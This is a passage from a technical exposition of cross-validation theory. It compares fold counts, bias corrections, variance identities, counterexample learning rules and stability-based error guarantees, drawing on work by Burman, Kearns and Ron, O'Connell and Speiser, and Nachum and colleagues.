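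All three results concern S, the risk of picking one of the V fitted predictors at random for each new case, rather than the full-sample risk F. Kalai (2001), in *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, defends this choice by arguing that if the learning rule is a black box, testing the V predictors guarantees nothing about any other predictor. The rule might, for instance, run out of memory on the full data set and return a very poor predictor. One exception is the average of the V predictors, which has a risk of at most S if they output probabilities and the loss is convex.

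A user who retrains therefore still needs evidence that S and F are close. Anthony and Holden's earlier bounds were meant for F, which is why they depended on the VC dimension. In the running example, the learning curve suggests that the expected gap is small, between 0.0006 and 0.003 for ten folds, but Blum and colleagues' theorems don't show this.

### Progressive validation

Blum and colleagues also propose a way to train on more data without rotating folds. The user withholds s examples, trains on the rest and tests the predictor on the first withheld example. The user then adds that example to the training set, retrains, and tests the new predictor on the second withheld example, continuing until all s have been used. The average of the s losses again estimates the error of a predictor chosen at random, this time from all s predictors.

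With 1,000 examples and s = 200, the training sets grow from 800 to 999 examples. This roughly halves the bias of an ordinary 80/20 split, from 0.0013 to 0.0006 on the fast curve and from 0.0065 to 0.0031 on the slow one.

The estimate is at least as precise as one from a fresh test set of size s. Each withheld example is new to the predictor it tests, even though that predictor has trained on the earlier ones. The deviations of the individual losses from their predictors' risks are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add. Hoeffding's inequality also holds with all s examples. For the 0–1 loss, the variance is the average of Rᵢ(1−Rᵢ) divided by s, where Rᵢ is the risk of the i-th predictor. Testing the random-choice predictor on s new examples gives a variance of R̄(1−R̄)/s, where R̄ is the average risk, which is at least as large. If half the predictors had a risk of 0.1 and half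 0.3, the numerators would be 0.15 and 0.16.

Blum and colleagues tested progressive validation on simulated data with 1,000 yes/no features, one of which always matched the label. Their learning rule discarded every feature that contradicted a training example and let the remaining ones vote. Each example eliminates about half of the useless features, so the error stays near 50% until there are roughly ten examples and then drops quickly. Progressive validation with five initial training examples and ten test examples gave a better predictor and a more accurate error estimate than a hold-out split with nine training examples and ten test examples. The problem suits the method unusually well because a few more training examples reduce the error so much.

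On the fast curve, progressive validation estimates the full-sample risk with an RMS error of about 0.014 at best, when it starts with 200 training examples and tests on 800. This error is lower than that of the best single split but higher than that of ten folds with negligible covariance, and progressive validation takes 800 fits instead of ten. Its advantage over the folds is that its deviations are uncorrelated for every learning rule.

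### Cornec's bound for V folds

The Hoeffding bound above depends on the size of one fold, so it gives no credit for averaging. Cornec proves a bound that does, for predictors from a class with VC dimension d. As printed, Proposition 4.7 is

P(T − S ≥ ε) ≤ 2^V·exp(−nε²/(64·K))

K = √(d·ln(2(2n/V+1))) + 2

The exponent contains n, where Hoeffding's contains n/V. The proof gets there by making the folds independent:

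1. On each fold, replace the deviation Dᵢ by the largest gap between test error and risk for any predictor in the class. This can only increase it.
2. The largest gap depends on the examples in that fold and not on the training data. Since the folds are disjoint, the V largest gaps are independent.
3. Uniform convergence makes a large gap on any one fold exponentially unlikely, and averaging V independent gaps strengthens the exponent by a factor of V.

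The drawbacks are the factor 2^V and the dependence on d, which appears because step 1 allows for the worst predictor in the class on every fold.

The printed statement is also missing a square. In the last line of the proof, the bracket that becomes K is squared, so the denominator should be about 64·K². For ten folds, 1,000 examples and d = 10, K is 9.7, so the printed exponent is about ten times too large. Theorem 4.9, which adds this term to the general bound on T − F, has the same error.

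Cornec concludes that the probability of a given error falls exponentially as the number of folds grows, even if their size is fixed, provided that it exceeds some minimum. This remains true when the square missing from the printed formula is restored, but the minimum is larger. The exponential has to outweigh 2^V, which requires more than 64·K²·ln(2)/ε² examples in each fold. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 4 million examples per fold, compared with 240,000 by the printed formula. Hoeffding's inequality already gives ±0.0007 for a single test fold of 4 million. With 1,000 examples in ten folds, the corrected bound on the probability is above 800 even for a deviation of 1, so it is uninformative.

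### Does crossing beat hold-out for large samples?

Cornec's second argument for crossing is the comparison of training terms mentioned earlier. For fixed p, Cornec gives the ratio of the term for symmetric schemes to the term for hold-out as

(2n(1−p)+1)^(4dp/(1−p))·exp(−npε²)

The exponential eventually outweighs the power of n, so the ratio tends to zero. With d = 10, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the ratio falls below 1 at about 230,000 examples.

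But this ratio uses the exponents of a lemma (4.1), and the theorems divide ε by different constants. The answer depends on which versions one compares:

| Source of the exponents | Symmetric scheme | Hold-out | Ratio tends to zero if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 4.1 and its hold-out counterpart | nε² | n(1−p)ε² | always |
| Theorems 4.5 and 4.10, as printed | nε²/64 | 2n(1−p)ε²/25 | p > 0.80 |
| Same theorems, hold-out exponent corrected | nε²/64 | n(1−p)ε²/25 | p > 0.61 |
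| Corollary 4.1, hold-out exponent corrected | nε²/25 | n(1−p)ε²/25 | always |

V-fold cross-validation has p = 1/V, which is at most 1/2, so the theorems don't support the claim for any number of folds, with or without the correction. Corollary 4.1, the version for large test sets, does support it, but only by comparing upper bounds. Blum and colleagues' inequality is better evidence for rotating the folds because it compares the errors themselves, although only for the target S.

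### Rules for which rotation gains little or nothing

The strict inequality excludes V = n and V = 2, and each case has a counterexample. For leave-one-out (V = n), Blum and colleagues use a parity rule from Kearns and Ron, which predicts "positive" for every new case if the training set has an even number of positive examples, and "negative" otherwise. If the full data set has an even number of positives, leaving out a positive example makes the count odd, so the rule wrongly predicts "negative". Leaving out a negative example keeps the count even, so the rule wrongly predicts "positive". The leave-one-out estimate is then 1. If the number of positives is odd, every prediction is correct and the estimate is 0. When half of all cases are positive, the true risk is always 1/2, so the estimate is off by 1/2 on every data set. All n test errors are identical, so their average is no more accurate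 than the error on a single test example.

In the two-fold example, the data are whole numbers drawn evenly from 1 to some even limit, and every true label is 0. The rule measures the share q of even numbers in its training set. It then gives label 1 to even numbers with probability q and to odd numbers with probability 1−q, so its risk is 1/2 whatever q is. If the shares in the two folds are q₁ and q₂, the expected test error is

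q₁q₂ + (1−q₁)(1−q₂)

whichever fold does the testing. With shares of 0.6 and 0.7, both test errors are 0.54. The second fit only repeats the first, although the two training sets have no example in common.

Between these extremes, rotation always helps a little under the conditions of the theorem, but the 2025 paper by Nachum and colleagues shows that the gain can be limited to a constant factor. Their "square-wave" rule also ignores the features. It counts the training labels equal to 1, divides by the square root of the fold size m = n/V, and rounds down. If the result is even, it predicts 0 for every case; otherwise it predicts 1. With folds of 100 examples, the prediction flips each time the count rises by ten.

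Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, so the risk is always 1/2. The number of ones in a fold of 100 typically varies by about five in either direction, which is often enough to flip the prediction. Each fold therefore strongly influences the predictor tested on another fold, however much data the two training sets share. The square-wave rule is this sensitive at every count, unlike a majority vote, which would be this sensitive only near a tie.

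For three or more folds of sufficient size, the covariance between two folds is about 0.0424/m. The variance of one fold is 1/(4m), so the correlation is about 0.17, and the variance formula gives

Var(T) ≈ [0.17 + 0.83/V]·Var(T₁)

Averaging over ten folds divides the variance by about 4 instead of 10. With more folds, the factor can't exceed about 6, as long as each fold is still large. The worst-case squared error for these rules is therefore of order V/n, the same as for a hold-out test on one fold.

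The rule has to match the fold size, so each number of folds has its own counterexample, and nobody would use such a rule in practice. But these counterexamples mean that the full gain from V folds can't be proved for every learning rule. For a linear classifier with 9 features and 900 training examples, exchanging 100 of the examples should change few predictions, so a small covariance is plausible. The RMS error of ten folds is then probably much closer to 0.0115 than to the 0.036 of a single fold.

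## How many folds to use

The usual advice is to use five or ten folds. More folds generally reduce the bias, because each training set is closer in size to the full sample, but leave-one-out is often said to have high variance. Whether it does depends on the learning rule. For many smooth rules, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any number of folds, but for a rule that can reverse all its predictions because of one training example, it can be less accurate than a single hold-out split.

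### Where five and ten come from

The preference for five folds goes back at least to Breiman and Spector (1992), who used simulations to study how to choose between regression submodels. They were surprised to find that five-fold cross-validation did better than leave-one-out at both selecting and evaluating submodels.

The best-known source for using ten folds is Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995). Kohavi ran two learners, the decision-tree program C4.5 and a naive Bayes classifier, over half a million times in total on real-world data sets. He varied the number of folds, whether the folds were stratified, and the number of samples in the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement. According to Cademartori's summary, ten-fold stratified cross-validation was best for model selection, even for users with enough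 computing power for more folds.

That recommendation is about choosing among classifiers, which is a different task from measuring the risk of one. Martin and Hirschberg (1995), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I*, compared the bias and precision of several methods of measuring error and favoured cross-validation with ten folds "or greater". Efron and Tibshirani (1997) called cross-validation nearly unbiased but potentially highly variable, but they were comparing it with the bootstrap. The evidence against leave-one-out as a measure of risk is therefore weaker than the recommendation suggests.

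### The bias, and a way to remove most of it

Burman (1989), in *A comparative study of ordinary cross-validation*, worked out how the bias depends on V. For predictors that respond smoothly to the data,

bias ≈ c/((V−1)·n)

where c is roughly proportional to the number of fitted parameters. The fast learning curve from earlier, 0.15 + 5/t, follows this formula exactly with c = 5. The slow curve, 0.10 + 1.74/√t, lies outside Burman's setting and has a larger bias.

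The next table gives the bias for 1,000 examples on both curves, and the RMS error if the covariance between folds is negligible.

| Folds | Training size | Fast: bias | Fast: RMS | Slow: bias | Slow: RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.0050 | 0.0126 | 0.0228 | 0.0258 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.0013 | 0.0115 | 0.0065 | 0.0133 |
| 10 | 900 | 0.0006 | 0.0115 | 0.0030 | 0.0119 |
| 20 | 950 | 0.0003 | 0.0115 | 0.0014 | 0.0116 |
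| 1,000 | 999 | under 0.0001 | 0.0114 | under 0.0001 | 0.0114 |

On the fast curve, using more than five folds makes no visible difference. On the slow curve, going from five to ten folds cuts the RMS error by about a tenth, and going from ten to 1,000 cuts it by another 4%.

Burman also proposed a correction for users who can't afford many folds. It needs no fits beyond the V fold predictors and the full-sample predictor:

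1. Compute the ordinary cross-validation estimate T.
2. Add the training error of the full-sample predictor on all n examples.
3. Subtract the average error of the V fold predictors, each measured on all n examples, including the ones it trained on.

To see why this works, suppose that a predictor trained on t examples has risk R∞ + c/t and training error R∞ − c/t, as is approximately true in least-squares regression. Each fold predictor trains on t = n(1−1/V) examples. Its error on all n examples (step 3) weights its training error by 1−1/V and its test error by 1/V, which gives R∞ − (c/n)·(V−2)/(V−1). The full-sample predictor's training error (step 2) is R∞ − c/n. Step 2 minus step 3 is therefore −c/((V−1)n), the bias with its sign reversed. For an empirical risk minimiser, the correction can never raise the estimate, because the full-sample predictor has the lowest error on the n examples.

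Burman tested the correction by fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, with 40,000 simulated data sets. With 24 examples, the average risk of the fitted line was 2.32, and the errors of the estimates were as follows:

| Folds | Bias | Standard deviation | Bias, corrected | Standard deviation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.81 |
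| 4 | 0.07 | 0.84 | under 0.001 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.82 | under 0.001 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – | – |

Bias and scatter fall as V rises, and leave-one-out has the least of both among the uncorrected estimates. The correction also reduces the scatter, most of all for two folds, but Burman still advises against using two folds if the user can avoid it.

The derivation assumes a smooth response to the data, so the correction is less well justified for 0–1 loss, where a small shift in the decision boundary either changes a predicted label or has no effect. It should still work reasonably well when the test sets are large enough to smooth out these jumps.

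### What more folds do to the variance

Burman expanded the variance of the corrected estimate's error, T − F, in powers of 1/n:

Var(T − F) ≈ γ₀/n + [γ₁·V/(V−1) + 2γ₂]/n²

The constants γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂ depend on the learning rule and the data distribution, and γ₀ and γ₁ are positive. The number of folds appears only in the 1/n² term, which always decreases as the number of folds increases. For a correctly specified straight-line regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², γ₀ is 2σ⁴, γ₁ is 16σ⁴ and γ₂ is zero. In this case, with 1,000 examples, two folds give less than 1% more variance than leave-one-out.

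Arlot and Lerasle (2012), in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*, found an exact formula in a setting where the algebra is tractable. The task is to estimate a probability density, for instance by a histogram, and the loss is the squared distance between the estimated density and the true one. They wanted to know how reliably cross-validation ranks two candidate models, so they computed the variance of the difference between two bias-corrected estimates:

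a + (1 + 4/(V−1) − 1/n)·b

Here a and b depend on the two models and on n, but not on V. Ignoring the tiny 1/n term, the factor multiplying b is 5 for two folds, 2 for five folds, 1.44 for ten and 1 for leave-one-out. Going from two folds to five achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in this factor, and going from two to ten achieves nearly nine tenths.

The number of folds, V, matters more for ranking models than for estimating one model's risk. The variance of a single model's risk estimate includes a term of order 1/n that doesn't depend on V, and this term is usually the largest part. In a comparison of two similar models on the same data, most of that term cancels, so the part that depends on V makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

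Arlot and Lerasle checked this on 10,000 simulated samples of 500 observations, choosing among histograms with two bin widths. They divided the loss of the selected histogram by the loss of the best one in hindsight. In the harder of two settings, the average ratio with the bias correction was 10.2 for two folds, 7.5 for five, 6.9 for ten and 6.4 for leave-one-out. Without the correction, it stayed between 6.2 and 6.4 for every number of folds. The uncorrected bias acts as an extra penalty on complicated histograms, which happened to help in this setting. Because the bias is largest for two folds, it offset their extra variance. Someone who saw only the uncorrected results might well conclude, wrongly, that V doesn't affect the variance.

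### Two weights for every example

O'Connell and Speiser extend the calculation to almost any learning rule and splitting scheme. They start from the two ways in which an example affects the estimate: through its own loss when the user tests on it, and through the predictors that it helps to train. For a given set of splits, each example i therefore has two weights:

- the validation weight vᵢ is its share of all the test evaluations;
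- the training weight wᵢ is its share of all the training use.

Each set of weights adds up to 1. If every training set has the same size, the variance is exactly

Var(T) = A·Σvᵢ² + B·Σwᵢ² + 2C·Σvᵢwᵢ + joint effects

The constants A, B and C describe the learning rule and the data. A measures how much examples differ in difficulty. It is the variance, from one example to the next, of the expected loss over all the training sets that might be used to predict that example. B measures how strongly a single training example shifts the predictor's expected risk, scaled up by the size of the training set. C is the covariance between an example's expected loss and its effect on the risk when used for training, and it can be negative. The last term contains everything that depends on two or more examples in combination.

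In V-fold cross-validation, the user tests on every example once and trains on it V−1 times, so both weights are 1/n for every example. The formula reduces to

Var(T) = (A + B + 2C)/n + joint effects

The first term no longer depends on V. A, B and C still can, because they depend on the training size, but for most rules they become nearly constant as the training sets grow. One exception is ridge regression with a penalty set in proportion to the full sample size. The penalty then stays the same when V changes the training size, so changing V also changes the learning rule.

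Overlap between training sets creates covariance between the test losses, but O'Connell and Speiser show that this covariance adds up to (B + 2C)/n, to first order, for every V. With more folds, any two training sets share more examples, but each example's total training weight stays at 1/n. This undercuts the standard argument against leave-one-out, which is that its 1,000 training sets are almost identical, so the 1,000 test losses are highly correlated and averaging them does little to reduce variance.

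### Why random splits are noisier

Monte Carlo cross-validation has uneven weights, because chance decides how often the user tests on each example. With ten random splits and a test fraction of 0.1, about 35% of the examples are never in a test set, while others are in two or three. For J random splits, this adds

(1/(nJ))·[A·(1−p)/p + B·p/(1−p) − 2C]

to the first-order variance. The extra variance is never negative, and it shrinks only as the number of splits grows.

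O'Connell and Speiser checked the identity by simulation. They used a Nadaraya–Watson smoother with a fixed bandwidth and two features. It predicts the probability of label 1 as a weighted average of the training labels, with larger weights for nearer examples. The loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label. Split noise is the part of the variance that comes from randomly assigning examples to folds or splits. The variances over 100,000 data sets of 250 examples each were as follows, in units of 10⁻⁴.

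| Scheme | Fits | Variance | Of which split noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 1.199 | 0.180 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 1.039 | 0.026 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 1.020 | 0.010 |
| Leave-one-out | 250 | 1.010 | 0 |
| 10 random splits, 50% for training | 10 | 1.068 | 0.052 |
| 10 random splits, 90% for training | 10 | 1.515 | 0.504 |

Ten-fold cross-validation and ten random 90/10 splits both fit ten models, each on 90% of the data, but the random splits have nearly 50% more variance. Without the noise from how the data are split, both have a variance of about 1.01. O'Connell and Speiser prove that the two variances are equal in general once this noise is removed, because the remaining variance depends only on the training size and the sample size.

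Burman had already found the same pattern. In the simulation with 24 examples, three random splits with a third of the data for testing gave a standard deviation of 1.01, compared with 0.88 for three folds. With six random splits, it was still 0.92.

The differences between fold counts shrink quickly as the number of examples grows. With 250 examples, two-fold cross-validation had 19% more variance than leave-one-out, but with 1,000 it had only 4% more.

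Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to do it. That doesn't quite guarantee it the lowest variance of all, since its training sets have a different size from those of ten folds. O'Connell and Speiser prove that it does have the lowest, up to terms smaller than 1/n², under three conditions:

- joint effects of three or more examples are negligible;
- the effects of pairs settle down as the training sets grow;
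- the first-order variance A + B + 2C doesn't rise with the training size.

Some artificial cases break the third condition, but it would be odd for a sensible learner to produce a noisier estimate just because it had more training data.

The ranking also depends on the performance measure. The area under the ROC curve compares each positive example with each negative one, but ordinary V-fold cross-validation can compare two examples only if they share a test fold. It therefore compares a tenth of the pairs with ten folds and none with leave-one-out. In the same simulation with 250 examples, five folds gave the lowest variance for this measure, 7.70 × 10⁻⁴, against 7.79 × 10⁻⁴ for ten folds and 8.57 × 10⁻⁴ for two.

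### A rule for which two folds are best

The two papers by Nachum and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, using one of the simplest learning rules there is. The majority rule ignores the features, counts the training labels and predicts the more common one for every new case. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses. The risk is then 1/2 whatever the rule predicts, so there is no bias or substitution error. The formula for the mean squared error given earlier then reduces to

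1/(4n) + (1 − 1/V)·Cov(T₁, T₂)

In their 2026 paper, Nachum and colleagues derive the covariance between two folds exactly. With folds of size m = n/V, it is

Cov(T₁, T₂) = 2⁻ⁿ · Σⱼ C(m−1, j)² · C(n−2m, ⌊(n−m)/2⌋ − j)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and j runs from 0 to m−1. For 1,000 examples, this gives:

| Scheme | Mean squared error | RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fresh test examples | 0.00025 | 0.016 |
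| 2 folds | 0.00041 | 0.020 |
| 5 folds | 0.00049 | 0.022 |
| 10 folds | 0.00060 | 0.024 |
| 100 folds | 0.0014 | 0.038 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0066 | 0.081 |
| Single hold-out set of 100 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |

Two folds are best, and Nachum and colleagues prove that this remains true for every sufficiently large even n. Leave-one-out does worse than a single split that tests on only 100 examples. This doesn't conflict with the inequality of Blum and colleagues, which guarantees only that V folds are no worse than a test on one fold, and in leave-one-out one fold is a single example.

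Nearly all of the leave-one-out mean squared error comes from exact ties. Suppose the data contain 500 zeros and 500 ones. Leaving out a one creates a majority of zeros, so the rule wrongly predicts 0. Leaving out a zero makes it wrongly predict 1. All 1,000 predictions fail, so the estimate is 1 instead of 1/2. An exact tie has a probability of about 2.5%, so its squared error of 1/4 contributes 0.0063 of the total 0.0066.

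In the other 97.5% of data sets, leaving out one example doesn't change the majority, and leave-one-out has an RMS error of only about 0.016, which is better than two folds. Its average error is large because it is far off in the few data sets with a tie.

Larger folds make this failure less severe. After an exact tie, a test fold with extra ones leaves a training set with extra zeros, so the rule still predicts the minority label in that fold. But in a fold of 100 examples the imbalance is usually small, and the estimate averages about 0.54. With two folds of 500, it averages about 0.51. Repeating the procedure with new partitions wouldn't help, because every partition of tied data pushes the estimate upwards.

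The general rate follows from a similar argument:

1. The number of ones in a fold of m examples typically varies by about √m. Removing a fold can therefore reverse the majority only if the whole sample is within about √m of a tie.
2. The sample's own count varies by about √n, so this has a probability of order √(m/n), which is 1/√V.
3. When it happens, two folds' test errors have a covariance of order 1/m, or V/n.
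4. Multiplying the two gives √V/n.

The majority rule becomes more stable as V grows, meaning that removing a fold is less likely to change its prediction. But the cross-validation estimate gets worse, because the covariance in step 3 grows faster than the probability in step 2 falls.

### A limit for every empirical risk minimiser

The example applies beyond the majority rule, because any empirical risk minimiser can be made to behave like it. Suppose two predictors in the class disagree about some point x, every example has the features x, and a fair coin decides each label. A predictor's training error then depends only on the label it gives x, so minimising that error means choosing the majority label.

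For every V and every empirical risk minimiser with at least two predictors to choose from, there is a distribution on which cross-validation has a mean squared error of at least order √V/n. An independent test set of n examples has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4n) on any distribution. If the number of folds grows with n, cross-validation cannot match that rate in the worst case for any empirical risk minimiser. Even with the best V, cross-validation's mean squared error on this distribution is 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64, times that of n fresh test examples.

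The bound applies to the linear classifier in the running example only when all 1,000 examples have identical features and random labels. It rules out a guarantee that holds for all distributions, but it doesn't apply to a problem where the classifier gets 84.5% of cases right.

### How both results can be true

O'Connell and Speiser's identity also holds for the majority rule, but the first-order part vanishes when the labels are coin tosses. An example's own label doesn't affect its expected loss, apart from a small effect of how the rule breaks ties, because a rule trained on other coin tosses is equally likely to predict 0 or 1. The risk is always 1/2, so training on one more example doesn't change it. A, B and C are therefore essentially zero, and the whole variance comes from joint effects. The first-order result assumes that these joint effects are much smaller than 1/n, but here they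 are at least that large.

This exception is narrow, because a large V does much harm only when the rule is very close to switching between two very different predictors. If the coin lands on 1 with a probability of 0.6, 1 is practically certain to be the majority among 1,000 labels, and the rule behaves like a constant predictor. The mean squared error is then 0.00024 for every number of folds. With a probability of 0.55, exact ties occur in about one data set in 6,000 and raise the mean squared error of leave-one-out by about a fifth.

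O'Connell and Speiser give a more practical exception, one-nearest-neighbour regression. Each prediction uses a single noisy outcome, so the combined effect of a test example and its neighbour never averages out, however large the sample. In a small simulation with 25 examples, the split noise of five-fold cross-validation repeated six times was 2.8% of the remaining variance. A single run would have six times as much, about 17%, compared with about 4% when the learner predicted the average training outcome.

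A linear classifier with 9 features and 900 training examples is much closer to the smooth case. Removing a fold shifts the boundary slightly and changes the predicted labels of a few examples near it, whereas the majority rule changes all its predictions at once. If the features carried no information about the labels, the fitted boundary could change a lot between folds, and the majority rule would be a better model of the classifier's behavior. The user would notice this from an estimated risk near 1/2.

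### When too few folds are the problem

Nachum and colleagues (2025) place the majority rule at one end of a range. Two terms in their formula for the mean squared error, given earlier, depend strongly on the learning rule. These are the covariance between folds and the mean squared substitution error, E(S − F)², which includes the squared bias. They call the second term squared loss stability, although a small value means the rule is stable.

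These two terms can cancel each other only slightly. With 0–1 loss, the covariance is never below −1/(4(n−m)), which is about −0.0003 for ten folds and 1,000 examples. So if the risk varies little from one training set to another, a large value of E(S − F)² means a large error.

For the majority rule on coin tosses, E(S − F)² is zero and only the covariance matters, so few folds are best. Nachum and colleagues present a learner of linear functions in modular arithmetic as the opposite extreme. Each example has d features, each a whole number from 0 to q−1 for some prime q. The label is a weighted sum of the features modulo q, with unknown weights. The learner picks at random one of the sets of weights that fit all the training examples.

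With d independent examples, only the true weighting fits, so the risk is zero. With fewer, the learner almost always picks a wrong weighting. The risk is then 1 − 1/q, because two different weightings agree on a fraction 1/q of all inputs.

Suppose d = 950 and n = 1,000. The full-sample predictor is almost certainly perfect. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 900 examples, too few to determine the weights, so its error estimate is near 1 − 1/q. With 25 folds, the training sets have 960 examples and the estimate is almost certainly correct, and leave-one-out is even safer.

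Few real learners have such an abrupt change in their learning curve, but a milder form of the same effect occurs whenever the curve is still steep at n. The squared bias then makes up most of E(S − F)², and the table for the slow curve shows how quickly it falls as V grows.

### Choosing V for a particular problem

Computing time usually limits the number of folds. If fitting time is proportional to the size of the training set, V-fold cross-validation takes as long as V−1 fits on the full data, which is 4 fits for five folds, 9 for ten and 999 for leave-one-out with 1,000 examples. Least-squares regression is an exception, because a single fit gives all the leave-one-out errors. Each error is the example's ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where the leverage h measures how strongly the example's own outcome affects its prediction.

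There is also a choice between more folds and more repetitions. Repeated cross-validation is popular, though Vanwinckelen and Blockeel, in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, describe some confusion among researchers about best practice. The variance after R repetitions with new random partitions is

remaining variance + (split noise of one run)/R

so repetition can remove only the split noise. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with 250 examples, that was 1% of the variance for ten folds, 2.5% for five and 15% for two. Repetition doesn't reduce the bias at all. For the same number of fits, Burman found a single run with more folds slightly better than repeated runs with fewer. O'Connell and Speiser reach the same conclusion, given one further condition on how pairs of examples interact. With an unstable learner, or a measure that compares pairs of examples,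 repeating a moderate number of folds is the better use of the time.

A user who wants to measure the risk of the full-sample predictor could proceed as follows:

1. Start with ten folds, or with five if ten take too long. If even five are too many, use two or three with Burman's correction, provided that the learner responds smoothly to its data.
2. Estimate the bias from a rough learning curve and compare it with the standard error, about 0.0115 in the running example. A bias of a third of the standard error raises the RMS error by only 5%. If the bias is much larger than that, use 20 folds or more, or apply the correction.
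3. Count how many predictions change when the learner loses one fold. The user can do this without any new fits, by comparing each fold predictor with the full-sample predictor on the same examples. If a large share of the predictions change, don't use leave-one-out.
4. Repeat the whole procedure a few times with new partitions and look at the spread. In the running example, a standard deviation of 0.001 between runs would be negligible. At 0.005, the choice of partition would account for nearly a fifth of the variance, and averaging ten runs would remove most of it.
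5. If there is computing time left and the learner is stable, spend it on more folds.

For the linear classifier with 1,000 examples, the procedure probably stops at ten folds, because 990 more fits would at best lower the RMS error from about 0.012 to 0.0114.

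## Guarantees when the VC dimension is too large to help

VC bounds are useless for a class that can label its data in every possible way. With S(2n) = 2²ⁿ, the earlier bound on the expected gap between training error and risk is √(4·ln 2), or about 1.67, however large n is. One-nearest-neighbour always has this problem, and so do most neural networks with far more parameters than examples. Boosting combines a sequence of simple classifiers, each trained with extra weight on earlier mistakes. It can have the same problem when the sequence is long, because every added classifier enlarges the class.

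Stability-based guarantees depend on the learning rule rather than the class. Even if a rule chooses from an enormous class, removing one training example may hardly change the predictor it produces. Testing the new predictor on the removed example is then almost like testing the full-sample predictor on new data.

### Three kinds of stability

Suppose a user trains a rule on n examples, removes one and trains again. Hypothesis stability, which goes back to Devroye and Wagner, requires the two predictors to agree on most new inputs. In Kearns and Ron's definition, a rule has hypothesis stability (β₁, β₂) if the probability that the predictors disagree on a share β₂ or more of inputs is at most β₁. For the k-nearest-neighbour rule, by the argument given earlier, removing one example changes the prediction for an average of at most k/n of inputs, or 0.5% with five neighbours and 1,000 examples.

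Error stability requires only that the two predictors have similar risks. Suppose the two best predictors in a class have risks of 0.200 and 0.201 but make their mistakes on different inputs. An empirical risk minimiser that switches between them has poor hypothesis stability, because they disagree on about 40% of inputs, but its risk changes by only 0.001. Nachum and colleagues call the average version of error stability "loss stability".

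Uniform stability is the strictest of the three. It requires that one training example can change the loss on any possible example by at most β, whatever the data set. Learning rules that penalise large coefficients often satisfy it. *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* gives β = C²/(an) for such rules, where a is the weight of the penalty, n is the number of training examples and C limits how steeply the loss can change. With C = 1, a = 0.1 and n = 1,000, β is 0.01.

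The 0–1 loss can only change by 0 or 1, so a deterministic classifier has useful uniform stability under this loss only if its predictions do not depend on the training data. For classifiers, the guarantee therefore uses a continuous loss such as the hinge loss, which also penalises correct predictions made with little confidence. The hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on the expected hinge loss is also an upper bound on the probability of a mistake.

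Some definitions of stability measure the effect of replacing an example instead of removing it. Lei shows that the difference can matter, using a function that returns the average of the data and adds 1 when n is odd. Replacing one value hardly changes the result, but removing one changes it by about 1. Cross-validation trains on smaller samples, so it needs stability under removal.

### Is leave-one-out worse than the training error?

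Hypothesis stability gives a guarantee without any VC dimension. In the form that Kearns and Ron quote from Devroye and Wagner, with probability at least 1 − δ, the leave-one-out estimate T and the full-sample risk F satisfy

|T − F| ≤ √((1/(2n) + 3(β₁ + β₂))/δ)

Even with β₁ and β₂ equal to zero, this is 0.1 for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence. Kearns and Ron apply it to any rule that makes no training mistakes when some predictor in the class is perfect. Every predictor the rule might choose is then close to the perfect one, so any two of them are close to each other. Without a perfect predictor, the rule can switch between very different predictors of similar risk, as in the example above. Kearns and Ron introduced error stability to cover this case.

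Their main theorem requires error stability and a second condition, that the leave-one-out estimate is rarely much below the training error. An empirical risk minimiser always meets the second condition because, as shown earlier, its cross-validated error is never below its training error.

An empirical risk minimiser is also error-stable to some degree, because uniform convergence puts its risk close to the best in the class both before and after the removal. Kearns and Ron conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

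|T − F| ≤ (8/δ)·√((d+1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)

This bound matches the worst-case rate for the training error, apart from constants and the factor 1/δ. For 1,000 examples, d = 10 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 50, which is too large to guarantee anything. The proof uses the mean-zero argument described earlier for leave-one-out.

The same approach covers rules that choose a predictor at random, favouring those with few training mistakes. Kearns and Ron did not prove the second condition for heuristics such as C4.5 and neural networks trained by gradient descent, but they gave a reason to expect it. In gradient descent, each example moves the parameters to reduce the error on that example, so removing it should increase that error. This reasoning is strictly valid for only one step.

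### Why the VC dimension comes back

Error stability cannot replace the VC dimension entirely. Kearns and Ron construct a rule for labelling points on an interval, where the true label switches d times. The rule uses the true switching points if they fit the data and the number of training examples is even, but when the number is odd, it puts every switch as far left as the data allow.

Suppose n is even. The full-sample predictor has every switch in the right place, but leave-one-out tests predictors trained on an odd number of examples. When leave-one-out removes the example just to the left of any switch, the rule moves the switch past that example and mislabels it. Leave-one-out therefore counts about d extra mistakes, an error of about d/n, or 0.01 for d = 10 and n = 1,000. The theorem is stated for rules that minimise the training error, but the rule in the proof only comes close to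 doing so.

Another of their examples shows that error stability alone does not make the leave-one-out estimate accurate, even in a class of VC dimension 2. The inputs are whole numbers arranged in a circle, and every true label is 0. The rule labels half of the circle 1 and uses the sum of the training inputs to decide which half. Its risk is always 1/2, so its error stability is perfect. But when the user removes an input and tests on it, the predicted label depends only on the sum of all n inputs. All n tests therefore give the same result, and the estimate is 0 or 1 on every data set. This rule fails the second condition because its leave-one-out estimate can be far below its training error.

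### Choosing the test fraction from the stability rate

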